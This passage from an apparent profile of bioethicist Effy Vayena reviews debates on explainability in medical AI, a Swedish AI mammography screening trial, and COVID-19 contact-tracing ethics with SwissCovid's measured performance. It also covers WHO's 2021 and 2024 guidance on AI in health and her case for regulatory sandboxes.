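The ethical part applies the four principles of bioethics. Autonomy requires that patients can find out what a system is designed to achieve, since one designed to maximize survival may give bad advice to someone who mainly wants less pain. Beneficence requires that doctors know the reasons for a system's advice, so they can adapt it to each patient. Non-maleficence requires reducing opacity where methods exist, because opacity makes errors harder to catch. Justice supports explanations because they can reveal discrimination.

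Amann and colleagues conclude that explainability is necessary and that leaving it out threatens core values of medicine. But in their legal discussion, they say performance is enough where an explanation isn't possible. This exception is large if, as critics argue, good explanations of neural networks rarely exist.

### The case for proven accuracy

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, had argued against a general requirement of this kind in 2019. He points out that doctors often know that a treatment works without knowing why. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and they still aren't sure how lithium stabilises mood. Doctors have also harmed patients by relying on plausible explanations. Surgeons used to remove far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer, because theory suggested that this would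 keep the cancer from returning, until trials showed otherwise.

London concludes that where knowledge of causes is this incomplete, good test results are a better reason to trust a system than a good explanation. Choosing a less accurate system because people can understand it leads to avoidable misdiagnoses. He wants regulators to limit each system to the tasks at which it has proved accurate.

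One of his examples is a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated people with asthma as less likely to die. They did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. London says the network was right about who would die under normal care, and the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs care. He is correct, but the researchers noticed the problem because a simpler model that they could read had learned the same pattern. The example therefore supports giving explanations to developers more than giving them at the bedside.

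Amann and colleagues respond to the argument that doctors already rely on treatments they can't explain by saying that this doesn't justify doing without an explanation when one is available. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, doubt that current methods can usefully explain decisions about individual patients. A heat map, for instance, colours the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the software. The map may show that the software relied on the correct part of the lung, but not whether the software responded to signs of pneumonia or to something irrelevant in the same place. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough testing instead.

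Cohen moved in this direction too. In 2018 he wrote with Vayena and Blasimme that doctors must know the general logic of the software they use. He later co-wrote *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021), which argues that the benefits of explainable AI "are not what they appear". He may not have changed his mind, since a doctor can know roughly how a system works without getting a reason for each result. By contrast, *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can improve the combined accuracy of doctors and AI.

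Two of the 2020 authors, Amann and Vince Madai, later took a more cautious position in *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022), written by a group of 14 that did not include Vayena. The paper examines software that monitors emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerts the dispatcher to a possible cardiac arrest. Dispatchers recognise about 75% of these cases themselves. On past calls, the software found more cases and did so faster. But in a randomised trial, dispatchers who got the alerts did not recognise significantly more cases than those who didn't, because they rarely acted on them. The software raised many false alarms and didn't show which words had triggered an alert.

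The group thinks that valid explanations would help here, because a dispatcher who gets an alert without one can only obey or ignore it, but nobody had tested this. They conclude more generally that the need for explanations depends on the system, its users and how quickly they have to decide, and they warn against making explainability a legal requirement. This is a considerable retreat from Amann and Madai's earlier position. The Danish case doesn't refute London either, because he also calls for trials in real clinical use, and a trial exposed the problem.

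### Testing both sides on breast screening

A large Swedish trial offers a way to test the two positions. The papers in the dispute predate it, so the comparison is this report's own. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared screening with and without AI in about 106,000 women. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a neural network sorted the images by risk. Two radiologists read the high-risk images and one read the rest, with the software's support.

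Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, according to a summary by epocrates, a reference service for doctors. The false alarm rate was the same, with 98.5% of women without cancer correctly cleared in both groups. HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports that the rate of cancers that appeared between screenings was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be due to chance, but the results were enough to show that the AI group did no worse.

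This result favours London and Ghassemi. The 2020 paper said it was hard to imagine how any "black box" could satisfy the duty to do good, but here a neural network helped radiologists find more cancers. The software marks suspicious spots, which a radiologist can examine, but doesn't explain why it marked them. A Copenhagen dispatcher has no image to check and only seconds to decide, which may partly explain why accurate software helped the radiologists but not the dispatchers.

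The trial can't show that explanations are useless, because no group of radiologists received fuller ones. Accurate software also doesn't always help radiologists find cancer. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 examinations, half from women with cancer. With AI, the share of cancers they found fell from 81% to 75%, although they also raised far fewer false alarms. They missed 39 cancers that they had found without AI, and found 16 that they had missed without it. Cancer is much rarer in ordinary screening, so the Swedish figures are a better guide to clinical practice. But an explanation might have helped radiologists find some of those 39 cancers, and neither study can show whether it would have.

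Radiologists still read every image in the Swedish trial, so it also provides little evidence about software that works alone. A 2025 review of the arguments, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds a compelling case against unexplained systems that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

In their 2020 paper, Amann and colleagues worried that doctors would follow a system's advice to protect themselves, and this worry may grow as software improves. In *When Medical AI Works Well* (2026), the philosopher Inmaculada de Melo-Martín argues that a doctor who rejects a trusted system's advice may look reckless if the patient does badly. If the doctor follows the advice and the patient does badly, the hospital and the vendor share the blame. She can learn from a trial how often the software is right,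 but to justify overruling it for one patient, she needs a reason to think that this case is different.

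## Advice on COVID-19 tracing, WHO guidance and AI regulation

When governments began using phone data to slow the spread of COVID-19 in early 2020, Vayena had a few weeks to turn her general ideas about health data into practical advice for officials. She wrote most of it with colleagues at ETH. Over the next four years, she also co-chaired the expert group that developed WHO's two main documents on AI in health.

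### When governments may use phone data

Ienca and Vayena (2020), in *On the responsible use of digital data to tackle the COVID-19 pandemic*, called digital data and algorithms vital for predicting outbreaks and tracing contacts. They also set three conditions for collecting data from the people affected:

1. The collection must be proportional to the seriousness of the threat.
2. It must be limited to what a specific public health objective requires.
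3. It must have a scientific justification.

The second condition rules out using personal data where something less invasive would do. A ministry can use anonymised data from mobile networks to check whether people are staying at home. It can't use that data to warn a passenger who sat next to someone infected, so it may be justified in using data from her phone for that purpose.

Ienca and Vayena defend privacy partly because people who distrust the authorities are less likely to follow health advice, so careless surveillance could make an epidemic worse. They want governments to disclose which data they pass to third parties and why. They criticize a Chinese app that helped decide who had to quarantine and, according to the *New York Times*, seemed to share information with the police. As a good example, they cite Taiwan, which combined health insurance records with customs data on travel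 to find cases.

Combining those databases is also quite intrusive. Ienca and Vayena seem to accept it because the threat was serious and the Taiwanese authorities communicated well with the public. They also require compliance with data protection law. Public trust alone would be a weak basis for privacy, since a government that kept its surveillance secret might not lose any trust.

A month later Vayena and Ienca joined Urs Gasser of Harvard and two ETH colleagues to write more detailed advice, which *The Lancet Digital Health* went on to publish. In the preprint, Gasser, Ienca and colleagues (2020), in *Digital tools against COVID-19*, described four kinds of tool:

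- Proximity and contact tracing apps warn people who were near someone infected. Singapore's TraceTogether used Bluetooth to log nearby phones.
- Symptom checkers advise users on what to do about their symptoms and help the government follow the outbreak. Madrid had one.
- Quarantine tools check whether people are staying in isolation. Taiwan used phone data to track travellers in quarantine.
- Flow models use aggregated location data to show how a population moves, for instance to see whether a lockdown is working.

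Flow models usually intrude least on privacy. Quarantine tools raise the hardest questions about coercion, because they may not work if they are voluntary. Tools that need a phone exclude some people, and only 24% of adults in India reported owning a smartphone. Gasser and colleagues call digital tracing "misguided and irresponsible" in a country without large-scale testing, universal access to health care and an adequate safety net.

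They then give policymakers ten steps:

1. Agree on ethical principles and red lines.
2. Define the objective before choosing a tool, and work within ordinary law.
3. Compare the available tools to avoid getting locked into one.
4. Assess the risks, even under time pressure.
5. Plan for the whole life of the system, including later changes in its use.
6. Build in privacy from the start.
7. Assemble a team from several disciplines.
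8. Keep the public informed and consult it where possible.
9. Set up independent oversight, with regular reviews and rules for when to stop.
10. Keep records and learn from mistakes.

Several of these steps are just good project management. The second and ninth are harder for a government to follow, because a minister who has already announced an app may not want to accept that it serves no clear purpose, or that an outside body can end it. The ninth step applies Vayena and Blasimme's idea of systemic oversight and, like that idea, doesn't name the body that would have this power.

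### SwissCovid as a test case

Switzerland launched its tracing app, SwissCovid, on 25 June 2020. Vayena co-wrote a research agenda for such apps and an early evaluation of SwissCovid.

The app kept most of its data on users' phones. Each phone broadcast an identification number that changed regularly by Bluetooth and stored the numbers of phones nearby. A user who tested positive received a code, and if she entered it, the app sent the numbers her phone had recently broadcast to a central server. Other phones downloaded those numbers and compared them with their own records, so the server had no list of who had met whom. The app then warned anyone who had spent at least 15 minutes within 1.5 metres of her.

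About 1.9 million people, or 26.1% of residents aged 16 and over, used the SwissCovid app before the authorities switched it off on 1 April 2022. In *Performance of the Swiss Digital Contact-Tracing App*, Daniore, Nittas and colleagues (2022) studied the app across three variants of the virus.

| | Alpha, January to June 2021 | Delta, August to December 2021 | Omicron, January to March 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
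| Residents aged 16 and over with the app active | 24.4% | 22.3% | 21.5% |
| Share of all positive tests that users reported in the app | 9.9% | 3.9% | 4.6% |
| Share of issued codes that users entered | 64% | 32% | 27% |
| Positive results among users who got a warning and a test | 19% (7 of 37) | 29% (2 of 7) | 41% (11 of 27) |
| Positive results in the general population | 6% | 12% | 42% |

SwissCovid could warn someone only if both people had the app and the infected person entered their code. If app users had mixed at random with everyone else during the Alpha period, both people would have had the app in about 6% of encounters. Daniore and colleagues estimate that about 40% of infected users shared their result, which lowers the figure to 2.4%. Ballouz, Menges and colleagues (2022) found in *Individual-Level Evaluation of the Exposure Notification Cascade* that only six in ten contacts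 received a warning even when these conditions were met, which leaves between 1% and 2% of encounters. The true share was probably higher, because friends and families tend to make similar choices about apps, but SwissCovid must have missed most infections.

The warnings the app did send seem to have been useful. In the first two periods, people who received one were two to three times as likely to test positive as the general population, although this rests on only nine positive tests. Daniore and colleagues also cite a finding that users who got a warning went into quarantine a day earlier, on average, than contacts who didn't. This appears to come from a Zurich cohort study, *Adherence and Association of Digital Proximity Tracing App Notifications With Earlier Time to Quarantine*. The app may not fully explain the earlier quarantine, since people who install a tracing app are probably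 more careful anyway.

None of this shows how many infections the app prevented, and Daniore and colleagues say their data can't establish cause and effect. This is partly because the app protected privacy, which left researchers with little data to analyse. Ienca and Vayena's conditions can therefore conflict. Collecting less data makes it harder for a government to show that the collection was scientifically justified. Evaluations in other countries ranged from a substantial effect in England and Wales to a disappointing one in New South Wales.

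SwissCovid probably did some good and little harm to privacy, so it seems proportionate, but the evidence that it did little harm is much better than the evidence that it did good. Its main weaknesses, late codes and unreported results, had little to do with the privacy questions that dominated the debate. *In the shadow of privacy* (Ferretti and Vayena, 2022) argued more generally that during the pandemic people had overlooked ethical concerns about digital epidemiology other than privacy.

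### How WHO's expert group wrote the 2021 guidance

WHO's work on AI ethics predates the expert group. It held a first meeting on the subject in Miami in 2017, according to *Global health and big data* (Goodman, Litewka and colleagues, 2023). WHO's *Big data and artificial intelligence* describes a three-day meeting in October 2019, a month after the Director-General appointed the group, at which WHO brought together officials, academics, companies and civil society to start on the guidance.

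The experts then deliberated for 18 months, with Vayena and Majumder as co-chairs and Malpani as lead writer. Speakers from Google and Tencent addressed their meetings, and staff from organisations including Privacy International and the World Medical Association reviewed the text. The final text is a consensus among people with very different interests.

Members of the group also prepared interim advice on contact tracing, which WHO published in May 2020 as *Ethical considerations to guide the use of digital proximity tracking technologies*. According to ITU's edition of the group's 2021 guidance, some early digital tools for the pandemic met no objective standard of efficacy, and "an emergency does not justify deployment of unproven technologies".

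### What the six principles require

WHO's six principles apply to governments, developers and health services, but the guidance often does not specify who should act. Some of the duties below are therefore assigned to whoever seems best placed to carry them out.

| Principle | Governments | Developers | Health services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect autonomy | Pass and enforce data protection laws | Let clinicians override the system | Keep people in control of medical decisions and obtain valid consent |
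| Promote well-being, safety and the public interest | Require evidence of safety and accuracy before use | Keep measuring performance after release | Take care with diagnoses that patients can't get treated |
| Ensure transparency, explainability and intelligibility | Make sure that testing has independent oversight | Publish the system's data sources, assumptions and limits | Publish why they adopted a system and how they will evaluate it |
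| Foster responsibility and accountability | Give people who suffer harm access to prompt remedies | Specify what the system can do and under which conditions | Take responsibility for decisions made with algorithms, even unexplained ones |
| Ensure inclusiveness and equity | Keep the digital divide from widening | Use diverse data and, if necessary, oversample minorities | Watch for worse results in particular groups |
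| Promote responsive and sustainable AI | Prepare for job losses and retraining | Reduce energy use | Adopt only what they can maintain, and stop using what doesn't work |

The guidance has no separate principle for privacy. The experts put it mainly under autonomy, because privacy lets people control sensitive information about themselves, and add that it also prevents harm. Other guidelines more often treat privacy as a separate principle, and it was one of the five most common in the 2019 survey. The guidance nevertheless cites a mapping study as showing that privacy was "under-represented" in AI guidelines.

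Whether privacy is mainly meant to protect people's choices or to prevent harm could matter in practice. If it is mainly meant to protect choices, a patient's consent settles most questions about her data. Consent works less well for data that also concern her relatives, such as her genome, and the aim of preventing harm covers that case better.

The group took a middle position on explainability. It wants AI to be explainable "to the extent possible", acknowledges that this may reduce accuracy, and calls for rigorous testing wherever people will use a system. Alex John London, who had argued that proven accuracy matters more than explanations, was a member of the group. Whether or not he influenced the wording, it is probably consistent with both his view and the 2020 paper on explainability.

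The experts' most unusual proposal is that everyone involved in developing and deploying a system could share responsibility for the harm it causes, whatever they intended and however much control they had. Otherwise, when many companies and clinicians contribute to a decision, each can blame the others. Systemic oversight doesn't settle who must compensate a patient, and shared responsibility would fill that gap. It could also seem unfair to a small clinic that had no way of detecting a fault in its software.

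### Guidance on large multi-modal models

In January 2024, WHO published guidance on large multi-modal models, its term for general-purpose AI models that take in and produce several kinds of data, such as text and images. The guidance had the same co-chairs and lead writer, and WHO has since updated it. In the 2024 text, WHO doubted whether such models could do a wide range of tasks. It is now clear that they can, but most of the recommendations don't depend on this.

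The 2024 guidance divides responsibility among the developers who train a model, the providers who build it into a product, and the deployers who put the product to use. For example, a technology company might train a model, a smaller firm might turn it into an app that advises people on their symptoms, and a hospital might offer the app to its patients.

WHO wants the technology company to involve a range of people in the design, follow strict data protection rules when it gathers training data, and pay fair wages to the workers who label it. A regulator should assess the smaller firm's app and require evidence that it works before the firm can sell it. The hospital should tell patients about known errors, avoid using the app where it is unsuitable, and make sure that its price and available languages don't exclude people.

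Governments have the most to do. WHO asks them to:

- apply ethical and human rights standards to every model used in health care, however low its risk or large its benefit
- require independent audits and impact assessments after release
- fund computing power and datasets that developers can use if they follow ethical rules, a recommendation that the UN Innovation Network's summary puts first

WHO also states that companies' voluntary commitments are no alternative to government oversight. Ienca and Vayena had given the Council of Europe similar advice in 2020.

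If the app tells a patient to ignore chest pain and she has a heart attack, ordinary rules might require her to prove that a fault in the model caused the harm. That is close to impossible for someone who can't inspect the model. WHO suggests that governments could presume the model was the cause unless the company shows otherwise. They could also consider strict liability, under which the company pays even if it was not careless, or a fund that compensates patients without proof of fault.

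WHO acknowledges that strict liability may discourage the use of more sophisticated models. A compensation fund avoids much of this problem, but it gives companies less reason to prevent harm unless riskier companies pay more into it. The European Commission proposed a limited presumption of causality for AI in 2022 and withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### Criticism and uptake

Much of the press coverage was about poorer countries. Adam (2024), in *Medical AI could be 'dangerous' for poorer nations, WHO warns*, reported on the risk for people in lower-income countries. A model trained mostly on patients in rich countries may work badly elsewhere, and its developer may update it only for rich customers. Taha (2024), writing for SciDev.Net, quoted outside comment that countries with fewer resources need an active role in developing and governing these models, and also quoted support for WHO's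 position on liability.

These countries may also find the guidance hardest to follow. WHO expects national regulators to judge models even though, as it noted in 2024, the developers themselves don't fully understand why the models give certain answers. In its 2021 guidance, WHO had already warned that regulators in low- and middle-income countries may lack the capacity to assess even simpler AI. WHO recommends international cooperation, which could let small countries rely on assessments made elsewhere, but an assessment in Boston may be a poor guide to how a model performs in rural Malawi.

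Goodman and colleagues concede that "principles alone do not provide guidance" and that governments and companies still need help putting WHO's principles into practice. They want practical tools for programmers and legislators. Kenneth Goodman belonged to the expert group, and his co-authors include Malpani and the two WHO officials who led the work, so they are judging their own project, though they do so frankly. Kijewski, Ronchi and Vayena later wrote something similar about ethics tools.

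There is little evidence that WHO's guidance is being used. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality lists the 2021 guidance in *Ethics & Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health*, and the 2024 guidance appears in OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. These listings help people find the documents, but they aren't evidence that a ministry or hospital has changed anything because of them. Better evidence would be a law that adopts WHO's wording, or a hospital that rejected a product because it failed one of the six principles.

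WHO has continued to publish on AI, and its *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Health* lists briefs on traditional medicine, sexual and reproductive health, drug development and ageism. According to *Responsible AI @ WHO* (Pujari, 2026), WHO updated its rules for staff in January 2026 because employees were using unvetted public AI tools. The rules are meant to prevent problems such as data leaks and misinformation.

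### Vayena's public case for flexible regulation

In February 2023 Vayena wrote about medical AI in *The Economist* with Andrew Morris, another member of WHO's expert group. On the podcast *Regulating AI*, she argued for agile regulation, public involvement and regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try out products under a regulator's supervision before meeting all the usual requirements. WHO's 2024 guidance also suggests that governments explore sandboxes but ban experimental use of these models outside trials.

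This approach suits software that changes after approval, and it is close to the adaptivity and inclusiveness that Vayena and Blasimme called for in 2018. A hospital could try the symptom app on a few hundred patients, and the regulator could tighten the rules if the app gave bad advice. But a trial of that size would probably miss an error that affects one patient in 10,000, so sandboxes can't replace monitoring after release. Participating companies may also gain influence over the rules, which is one reason to involve patients.

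Vayena doesn't appear to have made any public statement on AI alignment or catastrophic risk from AI.
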